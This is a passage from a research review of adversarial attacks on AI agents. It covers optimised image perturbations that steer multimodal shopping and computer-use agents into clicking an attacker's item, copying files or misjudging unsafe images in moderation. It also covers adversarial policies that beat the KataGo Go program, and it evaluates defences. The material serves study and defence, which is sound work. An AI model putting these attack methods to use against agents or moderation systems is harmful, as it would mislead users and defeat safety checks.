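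The experiment also favoured the attacker in several ways. The patch was large, at 700 by 500 pixels, and the attacker could change each colour value by about 32 steps, twice the usual budget. Liu and colleagues prepared each patch on the same model they then attacked, and always displayed it in the same place. In a separate test, the target text appeared in 11 of 12 trials with the patch in its original position, but in none of 96 trials with the patch moved to one of eight nearby positions. All four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, so it would have taken the first step of the attack anyway.

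Still, the successful attacks could be hard for a user to notice. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file into the attacker's folder and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for.

### Aiming at the words that survive parsing

Han and colleagues designed their attack, WebMirage, to account for the later stages. The attacker controls a single picture, such as a product photo, and cannot know where on the page it will appear, which items will be next to it or which label the agent will give it. Han and colleagues therefore prepared the picture using many versions of the page, with the picture in different places and among different competing items. For each version, they worked out the picture's label and set the target to the command containing that label.

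The evaluation of WebMirage used 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, and on the test shop in VisualWebArena. It included only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack and in which it chose a different item from the attacker's, so every success means the attack changed the agent's decision. On average across four agent configurations, the browser clicked on the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the best earlier attack.

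Part of the improvement came from targeting only the tokens in the model's answer that survive parsing and so affect the click. Han and colleagues identified these tokens by analysing the agents' program code. This shortened the target from 88 tokens to 9.5 on average and raised the attack's success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

The attack optimises the average likelihood of all the target tokens. If the target is a full answer, most of those tokens belong to an explanation that the software will discard, so much of the small permitted change to the picture goes toward making the model write one particular sentence about a carpet. The attack could get nearly all of that sentence right and still miss the one letter that determines which carpet the agent clicks on. If the target contains only the tokens the software keeps, the whole change goes toward producing the label and the command, and the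 wording of the explanation doesn't matter.

The earlier attacks scored badly on the same tasks with the same perturbation budget, so their low scores had little to do with the agents' robustness. Chameleon is always designed to produce the same command, such as "click 3". If the page is rearranged and label 3 now belongs to a competitor's item, even a completely misled model will click an item the attacker didn't want. Wu and colleagues' attack, which Han and colleagues adapted for this comparison, is designed to change a caption or an explanation, and the command that follows may not match it.

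WebMirage reached 70.4% even when it targeted the full answer, so matching the label to each version of the page probably matters more than choosing the right tokens. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks, because Han and colleagues used them for a purpose they were not designed for. But it shows that an attack can have a low success rate because it was badly matched to the agent's software.

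Once an agent had clicked on the attacker's item, the attack usually succeeded. SeeAct, one of the agents, clicked on the item in 90.0% of cases and went on to complete the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Login pages, pop-ups and loading errors caused about nine in ten of the failures after the click. In AgentHijack, by contrast, more than half of the correctly parsed attacks failed to change the machine. A likely reason is that the WebMirage agents were already trying to buy or book something, so the attack only had to change which item they chose. An agent that runs an unrelated terminal command has to complete several extra steps correctly.

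As in Wu and colleagues' tests, picture size made a large difference. In a separate test on pages with four items, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time when the attacker's picture took up 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% of the time when it took up 10%. Page arrangement mattered less. Han and colleagues measured the 91.9% success rate on arrangements they had also used to prepare the pictures, and with SeeAct, new arrangements lowered success by about 2 to 8 percentage points.

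WebMirage needs white-box access to the model and to the agent's code. Han and colleagues tested it on older open models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. Pictures prepared on one model rarely worked on models from unrelated families. The researchers inserted the pictures in a browser they controlled, so that real customers would not see them. The pictures therefore never went through a website's upload process, which often resizes and compresses images and could have weakened the attack.

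### Newer models and agents that click on coordinates

Some newer open models are vulnerable to similar attacks. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) attacks Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, which their developers trained to operate computers. Such agents may give the screen coordinates of a click instead of a label. The coordinates the attacker needs then depend on where the picture appears, which the attacker cannot know in advance.

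Seip and Hein avoided this problem by targeting the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Let Ψ(P) be the attention on the attacker's picture and Ψ(V) the attention on the whole screenshot. The attack looks for an altered picture x′, within a budget of 8/255, that solves

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\Psi(P)}{\Psi(V)}\right],$$

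where the average covers different positions, different competing products and selected parts of the network. In words, the attacker wants the model to draw as much of its visual information as possible from one picture, wherever that picture is.

The agents had to choose one of five products in a mock shop. They chose the attacker's product about 20% of the time without an attack and 83.7% of the time on average with the altered picture. On the three models named above, Chameleon again did much worse, scoring 24% to 41% depending on the model and the form of the answer, compared with 78% to 99% for the attention attack. The altered pictures also worked on versions of the models that other developers had fine-tuned for their own purposes. A company that builds its agent on an open model may therefore be exposed even if it keeps its own version secret.

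Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, attacked the coordinates directly. The two models they studied, OS-Atlas and UGround, write coordinates one digit at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An error of one in the hundreds digit moves the click by 100 units, while the same error in the last digit moves it by only one. Ran and Zhao therefore weighted each digit by its place value. For a single three-digit coordinate, their attack minimises

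$$-\frac{100\log p_1+10\log p_2+\log p_3}{111},$$

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the model gives to the attacker's three digits.

An attack that targeted the whole answer, with every token weighted equally, moved the click to the attacker's chosen element in 13.1% of cases for OS-Atlas and 15.6% for UGround. The weighted version succeeded in 44.9% and 62.7% of cases. Targeting only the digits, without weights, succeeded in 35.2% and 50.7%, so most of the gain came from concentrating on the tokens that determine the click, as in WebMirage.

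Ran and Zhao also tried moving the average of the possible coordinates toward the target. This worked much less well, because a model writes the most probable digit rather than the average. Suppose the attacker wants the digit 5, and the model gives a probability of 48% to 1, 16% to 8 and 36% to 9. The average is exactly 5, but the model will write 1. Targeting the average works well when the attacker only wants the click to miss the right element, and that version of the attack made about three-quarters of clicks miss. In all of these tests the attacker could alter the entire screenshot, which a seller with one product picture cannot do. Ran and Zhao calculated where each click would land instead of running a live agent.

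### Cleaning the image and changing the labels

An agent can try to remove a perturbation by compressing every picture, blurring it or adding random noise before the model receives it. Each of these also removes details that the agent needs, so Han and colleagues measured clean accuracy, the share of tasks the agent still completes when nobody is attacking it. Clean accuracy is 100% before the pictures are processed because of how they selected the tasks.

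| Defence against WebMirage | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Weak noise (up to 8 steps) | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| JPEG compression (quality 75) | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Strong noise (up to 16 steps) | 45.7% | 58.5% |
| Randomised labels (SeeAct, shopping tasks only) | 11.7% | 15.9% |

Strong noise halves the attack's success rate, but the agent then fails about four in ten ordinary tasks. None of the milder options brings the attack's success rate below 75%.

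Han and colleagues tested a different kind of defence, randomised labels. WebMirage tries to make the model write a particular label, so they replaced short labels such as "A" with new six-character codes at every step. On SeeAct's shopping tasks, the attack success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%. Clean accuracy fell almost as far, to 15.9%, apparently because these models could not reliably match the codes to the right items. The low attack success rate may therefore be weak evidence of security, since an agent that can hardly choose anything is also hard to steer.

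Newer models might handle such codes better, and Han and colleagues suggest training models to use them, but nobody knows whether the protection would last. Randomised labels would probably do little against Seip and Hein's attack because it doesn't target a label.

Compression appears more effective in some other studies. Ran and Zhao found that JPEG compression or blur reduced the success rate of their targeted attack to between 2% and 5%, while lowering clean accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. But they had prepared the attack without taking either defence into account. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Seip and Hein's experiments, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker accounted for compression while optimising the image.

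Lin, Guo and colleagues tested a stronger method, a diffusion purifier, which adds noise to the image and then uses an image-generating network to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick the requested product from five on a page. The attacker could change one product photo by up to 64 steps, which is clearly visible but leaves the product recognisable.

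Against attackers who did not know about the defence, the agent with the purifier chose correctly on 87.5% of pages. With JPEG compression that reduced clean accuracy by the same 3 percentage points, it chose correctly on 40.0%. When the attackers optimised through the defence, accuracy fell to 57.5% with the purifier and 8.3% with JPEG compression. With a stronger setting of the purifier, the agent chose correctly on 80.8% of pages under this adaptive attack, but clean accuracy fell by 5.3 points.

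This makes the purifier the most promising image-cleaning method tested here, but the results are upper limits on its robustness. Its random noise makes the attacker's gradients less reliable, so a better attack might do more damage. The 57.5% also has a margin of error of about 12 points because it comes from only 60 attacked pages. The purifier takes about one second for each of the four passes that the agent needs per page.

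Lin, Guo and colleagues also found that purifying images lowers accuracy because the agent's decision depends on the same few pixels that the attacker alters. Purifying only the product photos lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the entire page. Shrinking the image to the small size the purifier was built for is much worse, since it blurs text. On questions about writing in photographs, purifying at that size lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 at full resolution.

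### Checking the action instead

Checking the agent's proposed action avoids the need to clean the image. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a verifier that receives the user's request and the next action but not the screen, so an altered image cannot mislead it. Liu and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation before an agent uses a terminal, copies files or stops a service. Neither team tested its proposal. Both would probably help against attacks like those in AgentHijack, because an action such as copying a private key has nothing to do with a request to write a work log.

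WebMirage is harder to catch this way because the user asked for a carpet and the agent clicks on a carpet. Han and colleagues tried WebGuard, which assesses how risky an action is before the agent carries it out, and the attack success rate stayed at 91.9%. To detect the attack, a verifier would have to determine which carpet best fits the request, and it may not be able to do that without examining the pictures.

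## Images that mislead models the attacker cannot inspect

WebMirage and the attention attack by Seip and Hein both need the parameters of the model they target. The companies behind the strongest agents keep those parameters secret, so an attacker using images has to rely on transfer from other models. When Wu and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o shopping agents in 2024, they achieved the attacker's goal in 10% to 19% of trials. Newer attacks make much newer models misdescribe images most of the time, but it is less clear how often a wrong description leads to a wrong action.

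### Aiming at features that models share

The usual surrogate is an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. Pictures of similar things get similar embeddings. CLIP, a widely used family of open models, combines an image encoder with a text encoder and gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. An attacker can therefore compute how similar the embedding of an altered butterfly picture is to the embedding of a photograph of a man asleep among cats, or of a sentence describing that photograph.

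Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used three CLIP models as surrogates for an attack called O-Attack. Write f for a surrogate's image encoder and g for its text encoder. The attacker has an original picture x with a true caption c, and a target picture x_t with a caption c_t. Leaving out some refinements, O-Attack looks for the permitted perturbation δ that solves

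$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl[\langle f_m(x+\delta),f_m(x_t)\rangle+\beta\bigl(\langle f_m(x+\delta),g_m(c_t)\rangle-\langle f_m(x+\delta),g_m(c)\rangle\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where M is the number of surrogates, β is a weight and the angle brackets measure the similarity of two embeddings. The first term pulls the altered picture toward the target picture and the second pulls it toward the target's caption. The third pushes it away from the caption of what the picture really shows.

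This formula doesn't include the model under attack, so the attack can work only if that model represents pictures in much the same way as the surrogates do. Nie and colleagues hypothesize that separately trained models come to share high-level features, such as whether a picture contains a cat. To test this, they gave 1,000 captioned photographs to two CLIP models and two open vision-language models and checked whether different layers of these networks matched on which photographs were similar. Many of the late layers matched, and some pairs of earlier layers matched more closely than the final layers did.

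Previous attacks used only the final layer, which may fit the perturbation too closely to one surrogate. O-Attack averages its objective over several late layers and subtracts a penalty when the surrogates' scores differ. If one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three surrogates and another scores 0.7 on each, their averages are equal. The penalty gives the higher final score to the second perturbation, which seems more likely to work on a fourth model.

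In a simplified version of the attack, using several late image layers instead of one raised the average success rate on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2%. This fits the hypothesis, but nobody outside the companies can compare their models' layers with CLIP's, so the claim that closed models share these features rests on the attack's success against them.

### Results on commercial models

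Nie and colleagues altered 1,000 pictures, each toward a randomly chosen photograph, within a budget of 16/255. Ten commercial models then described the altered pictures. O-Attack succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average. Of the earlier attacks, the best succeeded in 65.5%, and FOA-Attack, which uses the same three surrogates as O-Attack, in 44.0%. O-Attack's success rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its lowest rate was 62.3%, on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. The ten were not all their makers' best models, since Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller ones.

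Halving the largest permitted change to the image, to 8/255, cut average success on six of the models from 81.4% to 47.7%. The number of surrogates matters less than one might expect, since attacks built with a single CLIP model still succeeded 60.0% of the time.

A month later, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) described VISTA, an attack that also selects where in the picture to put the perturbation. It covers parts of the picture with grey squares, asks a model what the picture shows, and concentrates its changes on the regions that change the answer a lot when covered. The attacker can use the model under attack for this step, which takes 121 queries and costs about 15 to 21 US cents per picture, or an open model on their own computer.

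When the open model Qwen3-VL answered its questions, VISTA succeeded in 93% of cases on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the target itself raised these rates by only four to six points. The questions seem to matter most for models that are hard to fool. Without them, success fell from 70% to 19% on Sonnet 4.6, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5.

JPEG compression hardly reduced VISTA's success rate on GPT-5, but averaging neighbouring pixels cut it from 94% to 56% in a test with 50 pictures. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand to the three companies' ordinary chat websites, and 92% of them worked. That rate is higher than the 79% average in their main test, perhaps because of how they selected the pictures, but it suggests that the sites' processing doesn't reliably remove a perturbation.

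The newest models in the two papers are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their developers have all since released stronger models, which might respond differently.

### How close a description has to be

In both studies, the model under attack described the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success. Their scoring instructions define a score of 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required only 0.3, which on Nie and colleagues' scale means the descriptions share a general theme.

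The choice of threshold changes the results considerably. These are the success rates for the version of VISTA that queries its target:

| Score required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

Human judgments support the loose threshold. Three people judged 300 of the descriptions without knowing the scores, and their majority verdict agreed with the automatic one in 93.7% of cases. So most of the descriptions had moved to the target's subject, though they often lacked its details. On GPT-5, 91% mentioned at least one of three keywords chosen for the target, but only 22% mentioned all three.

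Some of O-Attack's successes also produced descriptions that mix the original image with the target. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat so that models would interpret it as a photograph of sheep in a field. Several models described sheep looking out of a red vehicle, in some cases with the boat's brand name on it. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 described some of the altered pictures as glitched or edited. A mixed description may be enough to mislead a program that sorts photographs by subject, but an agent that needs a particular colour or model number could still detect that something is wrong.

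Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Both teams tested M-Attack, an older method, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same budget. Nie and colleagues found a success rate of 42.8%, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found 9% even with their looser threshold. The pictures, surrogates and model settings could all have differed. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is unclear whether Sonnet 4.6 is one of the easier models to fool or one of the hardest.

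### Reasoning does not reliably help

Nie and colleagues attacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning did not consistently lower the attack's success rate on either model. On GPT-5.5, the rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high effort. In one case, the model described the picture correctly when it answered immediately, but described the attacker's scene after reasoning. The six-point rise may well be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that reasoning gives little protection than that it helps the attacker.

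VISTA's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 64% in the ordinary mode and 60% with extended thinking, but the average similarity score was much lower with extended thinking, at 0.27 compared with 0.50. Thinking may have made the descriptions less like the target without bringing many of them below the threshold of 0.3, in which case a higher threshold would have shown a larger benefit from thinking.

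McDonald and colleagues' explanation for the small gains in earlier tests fits these results. If the encoder's output already represents cats and a bed, it gives little evidence from which further reasoning could identify a butterfly.

Asking an agent to reconsider its choice has also given mixed results. Seip and Hein added a self-reflection prompt to four open agents choosing among products. Their attack's success rate fell from 93.3% to 66.6% on Qwen3-VL, but by only 0.2 points on GLM-4.6V. A system prompt that ranked the user's instructions above others lowered the success rate by at most 7.5 points, which is unsurprising because the attack contains no instruction.

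### From a wrong description to a wrong choice

When a decision depends only on what a picture shows, as in content moderation, a false description leads directly to a wrong decision. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. O-Attack cut the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Opus 4.8. The models often justified their verdicts by describing something harmless, such as a decorated kitchen.

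A shopping agent also sees prices, product names and competing pictures. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) tested whether a perturbed picture could outweigh a written price. In each of 200 scenarios based on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, the agent chose between two items under a clear price constraint, such as buying the cheapest option. The attacker altered the picture of the more expensive item within a perturbation limit of 8/255.

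Their attack, PriceBlind, has two objectives. One raises the probability that the surrogate writes the coordinates of the expensive item. The other, a version of the embedding objective, moves the picture's embedding toward the average embedding of 500 cheap products and away from its original position. Each objective alone succeeded in less than half of white-box trials, while the two together succeeded in 82%. Without an attack, the agent chose the expensive item in 4% of trials.

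PriceBlind also transferred to closed models, succeeding in 41% of trials on GPT-4o, 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The effect is substantial, because all three models chose the expensive item in only 2% of trials without an attack. But these models are old, and they only had to give the coordinates of one click for one screenshot. The attacker also knew the page layout in advance, which a real seller might not.

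Qian and Kang added a check that the item met the user's constraint before the agent acted. The check reduced the attack's white-box success from 82% to 12%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 96% to 88%. Combining it with an image encoder trained to resist perturbations reduced success to 9%. This kind of check works well for a price limit, because software can compare two numbers without interpreting the picture, but it would not help a user who asked only for a nice carpet.

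*TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) reports much higher success in changing what an agent prefers. The attack moves a picture's CLIP embedding toward words such as "luxury" and then redraws the picture with an image generator, so it has no limit on how much the pixels can change. Three open models had to choose the most desirable of four pictures, and the attack succeeded in 100% of cases.

However, an attack counted as a success if the models chose the altered picture in more than a quarter of trials, the rate expected from random choice, so the 100% doesn't mean that the agents always chose it. Kang and colleagues also started from deliberately unattractive versions of the pictures and tested candidates on the target model until one passed. They report that success stayed high when they raised the threshold, so the effect was probably larger than the definition requires.

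Seip and Hein tried TRAP on their own four agents, which had to choose among five products. The agents chose the product with the altered picture 17.6% of the time, compared with 20.7% when its picture was unaltered. Seip and Hein note that the redrawn pictures often looked unnatural. Wu and colleagues' older CLIP attack, at 19.7%, also did no better than unaltered pictures. Even a visible instruction on the picture to choose that product raised the rate to only 35.5%.

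These results suggest that moving an image's embedding is often not enough to change a model's choice. They don't rule out that a stronger attack would work, because Seip and Hein did not test O-Attack and limited the perturbation in Wu and colleagues' attack to 8/255, half the limit in O-Attack's main results.

Their own attention attack did not work on closed models either. They optimised one picture on three open models at once, which made it somewhat less effective on each than a picture made for that model alone. When shown this picture, agents using GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the product at a rate within a few percentage points of normal.

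### Why the success rates differ so much

| Study | What the attacker needed | Models attacked by transfer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | A description similar to the target's | Ten commercial models | 77.1% on average |
| Qian and Kang | A click on the more expensive of two items | Three older commercial models | 35% to 41% |
| Han and colleagues (WebMirage) | A click on the attacker's item | Open models from other families | 4.5% to 23.8% |
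| Seip and Hein | A choice of one product out of five | Two small commercial models | Close to the rate without an attack |

Part of the gap arises because the description tests give the model only the altered picture, whereas a shopping agent receives a screenshot in which that picture may be a small detail. Han and colleagues found that even their white-box attack became much weaker when the picture took up less of the screen.

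Changing how a model describes a product is also a different goal from getting an agent to buy it. If an attacker makes a carpet look like a flock of sheep, the description changes completely, but an agent looking for a carpet will ignore the product. To win a sale, the false content has to fit the user's request better than the competing products do. PriceBlind's aim was obvious because the user wanted something cheap. When every product on the page is acceptable, it is much harder to know which embedding would make an agent prefer one of them.

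Another likely cause is how the attackers prepared their pictures. WebMirage optimises the probability of particular tokens in one model, and Seip and Hein's attack optimises attention inside specific models. Neither targets features that many image encoders share. PriceBlind's success on GPT-4o rose from 13% with one surrogate to 41% with two, so preparing a picture for transfer can make a large difference. WebMirage's low rates show that this attack transfers poorly, but an attack on product choice designed for transfer might do better.

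The target's image encoder may also matter. In a small additional test, PriceBlind's success rate fell from 82% on a CLIP encoder to 45% on a SigLIP encoder and 39% on an InternViT encoder. Finally, a description can count as a success when it is only roughly right, but a click on the wrong product is a failure.

An experiment could separate these causes by testing the same altered pictures on the same closed models in several stages. The researchers would choose requests for which a false description of the picture should change the model's answer. For example, the user might ask for blue shoes, and the attacker might alter a photograph of red ones to make them look blue to the model. Each model would first describe the picture alone, then describe it within a full shopping page, then choose a product from that page. Finally, a live agent would try to complete the purchase. The researchers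 would run every stage with unaltered pictures as a baseline, and would repeat the test with and without accurate text beside the picture.

A large drop between the first two stages would mean that small pictures protect the agent, and that protection could disappear on a product page with one large photograph. If the false description survived on the full page but the choice did not change, the model would be relying on other evidence. Comparing runs with and without accurate text would show how much of that evidence came from the seller's words. Comparing O-Attack with WebMirage would show how much the results depend on the method of attack. Wu and colleagues' 2024 test came closest to this design, but it used a single model and an older attack.

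## Go-playing agents: retraining and search as defences

The attacks described so far all alter an image. An agent can also fail when everything it observes is accurate, if an opponent steers it into a situation that it misjudges. A strategy trained to do this to a particular agent is called an adversarial policy. Early adversarial policies defeated simulated humanoid robots, but these robots played below human level, which may be why they lost. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, which plays Go far better than any person. Their adversary won 97% of its games.

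### Why Go should be easy to defend

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. The search tries out promising moves and likely replies, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and revises the initial estimates. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

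The network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself. The network and search together play better than the network alone, so training the network to predict the search's choices improves the network, and the cycle repeats.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons to expect a strong Go program to resist attack. Its ordinary play is far above human level. They estimate that a version from December 2023 is superhuman with only 64 search visits per move. An opponent can choose only from a limited set of legal moves each turn, whereas someone altering an image can change every pixel. Go also has no fundamental conflict between playing well and resisting attack, because a perfect player would do both. Image classifiers, by contrast, often lose some accuracy on unaltered images when developers train them on perturbed ones.

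An attacker has many positions in which to look for a mistake, even though the choice of moves is limited. A game can last hundreds of turns, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but could not read its parameters or compute gradients. During a game, their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The attack consists of the moves that lead to a position. KataGo receives that position unaltered, so there is no perturbation and no perturbation budget. By contrast, the 2017 attack that steered Atari agents into chosen situations needed a new perturbation at every step.

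The adversary began with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved on to stronger versions and later gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules, which ended the game. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then repeated the training against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness, the cyclic attack.

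In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is normally safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

In the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as amateurs almost always do, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

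The adversary beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but loses to human amateurs. This is good evidence that it exploits a specific weakness in KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

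KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a March 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by counting how many of its four diagonal neighbours the opponent controls. This rule of thumb fails for groups that form a loop. Such groups are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network probably extrapolates from ordinary groups and gets the answer wrong. Other programs share the weakness to some degree. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

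### Retraining on known attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the new KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 version of KataGo, which had undergone a full year of this retraining. One new adversary used another cyclic attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. A second won 91% at 512 visits with a different method, the "gift attack". KataGo gives up two stones for no apparent gain and then needs to take one back. But the adversary has arranged the stones so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules of Go forbid.

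After the developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, the two adversaries' win rates fell to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the May 2024 version. This adversary built a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Its training started from an earlier adversary and took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), less than 1% of what KataGo's training took.

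Hand-picked positions cover only attacks that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a second defence, which alternated between attack and retraining for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary again to beat the improved defender.

The defender soon won more than 95% of games against each new adversary at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the older ones. But the adversary from the ninth round, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

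Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds, starting from an early version that did not yet use a cyclic attack. It still learned a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's training compute. Most of the defender's compute, however, was used in KataGo's original training. The new adversary took about a fifth of the compute used for the defence alone, which includes training the adversaries that the defender trained against.

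The repeated rounds also made the defender somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. An imperfect player can lose some skill when it is retrained on unusual games, though a perfect player would face no such trade-off.

Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defender took 282. A method that found varied attacks with less compute would therefore allow many more rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, describes one candidate method, MADRID, which searches for situations that expose an agent's mistakes without training an opponent.

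### Changing the network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points. A large ring might be hard for such a network to recognise because information must travel through many layers to get around it. In a vision transformer, every part of the board can draw on every other part within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with this design from scratch, using only games it played against itself. With 65,536 visits per move, it reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

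The change did not remove the weakness. The original adversary, which had not been trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The program even misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where information travels a much shorter distance.

The transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with about 21,700 for the original KataGo, and training its adversary took more than four times as long as training the transformer. The experiment shows that a transformer can have the same weakness, but it provides less evidence about how a larger, fully trained one would do.

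Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found that combining convolutional and transformer layers made a network less vulnerable to the original adversary. They trained two networks on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one that also had transformer layers. Each then played the adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed one in 23.9%. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and in Tseng and colleagues' experiments, new adversaries broke each defence.

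The KataGo project released a transformer-based network in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but does not mention cyclic attacks. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new network against an adversary trained to beat it. David Wu concluded in March 2026 that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. Rings can vary in size, the number and kind of eyes, and the groups fighting around them, and the network still misevaluates some combinations.

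### What more search buys

Search can miss the network's mistakes because it uses that same network to choose which moves to try and to evaluate the results. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that would save it. A similar problem affected the shopping agent whose evaluator read the same false captions as its policy model.

The table shows how often the adversaries won when the defender used less or more search.

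| Defender | Adversary's wins, less search | Adversary's wins, more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, not retrained | 97% (4,096 visits) | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds, fresh adversary | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) |

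More search helped in every case, but sometimes it took an impractical amount of computation. For the 2022 version, searching about 2,400 times as much lowered the adversary's win rate by 25 percentage points, and a single move would take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 points.

Search helps more when the consequences of a mistake appear sooner. In the gift attack, the damage comes a few moves after the mistake, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come so many moves before the capture that the search doesn't look far enough ahead to find it.

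The fresh adversary used a cyclic attack but still won almost no games when the defender used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues warn against concluding that the defender is safe at that level. The original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The last adversary in the series won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against a defender using more than 512.

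Three of the adversaries won between 55% and 91% of games even when they were limited to 64 visits and the defender had 512, so the adversaries were also not winning by searching more than their opponents.

### Three ways to measure robustness

Without a perturbation budget, researchers need another way to define robustness. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions and suggest they could apply to agents in general.

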